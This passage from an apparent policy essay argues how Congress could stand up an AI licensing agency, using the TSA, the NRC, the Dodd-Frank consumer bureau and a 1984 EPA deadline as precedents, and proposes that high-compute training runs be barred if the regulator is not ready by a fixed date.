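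Full licensing could begin in an existing office and move later. The TSA spent its first 15 months in the Transportation Department, then moved to the new Department of Homeland Security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was able to open 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it because it took over a working regulatory staff. An AI agency could likewise start with CAISI's testers, some of BIS's enforcement staff and specialists on loan from Energy.

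The move might never happen, because a department that has built up a valuable office will want to keep it, and companies that have learned to deal with one set of officials may oppose a change. Experienced staff may also leave if they don't know where they will be working in a year. The Dodd-Frank Act addressed these risks well by requiring the Treasury Secretary to set a transfer date, normally within a year, letting Treasury staff prepare the new consumer bureau in the meantime, and protecting transferred employees from dismissal for two years. An AI law could copy all three provisions. It should also give the interim head every power the permanent regulator will have, since the consumer bureau lost about six months of supervision after it opened because it lacked its full powers.

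The law must also set out what developers may do while they wait. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed federal framework under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it. If the same default applied during the start-up period, developers would benefit from delay, because every late rule would give them more time without oversight. They might also hurry to train or release models before the duties began.

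Congress has reversed that incentive before. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes, and barred companies from disposing of untreated wastes on land if the standards were not ready by May 1990. This gave waste producers a strong reason to want the standards finished, and the agency completed the last of them on time. A comparable AI law would forbid new training runs above a high compute threshold after a fixed date unless the regulator was ready to license them. The threshold would have to be well above the compute used to train existing models, so that a late rule did not shut down ordinary products. Delay would then hold back the most dangerous projects, and the developers with the most influence in Washington would press for the regulator to open.
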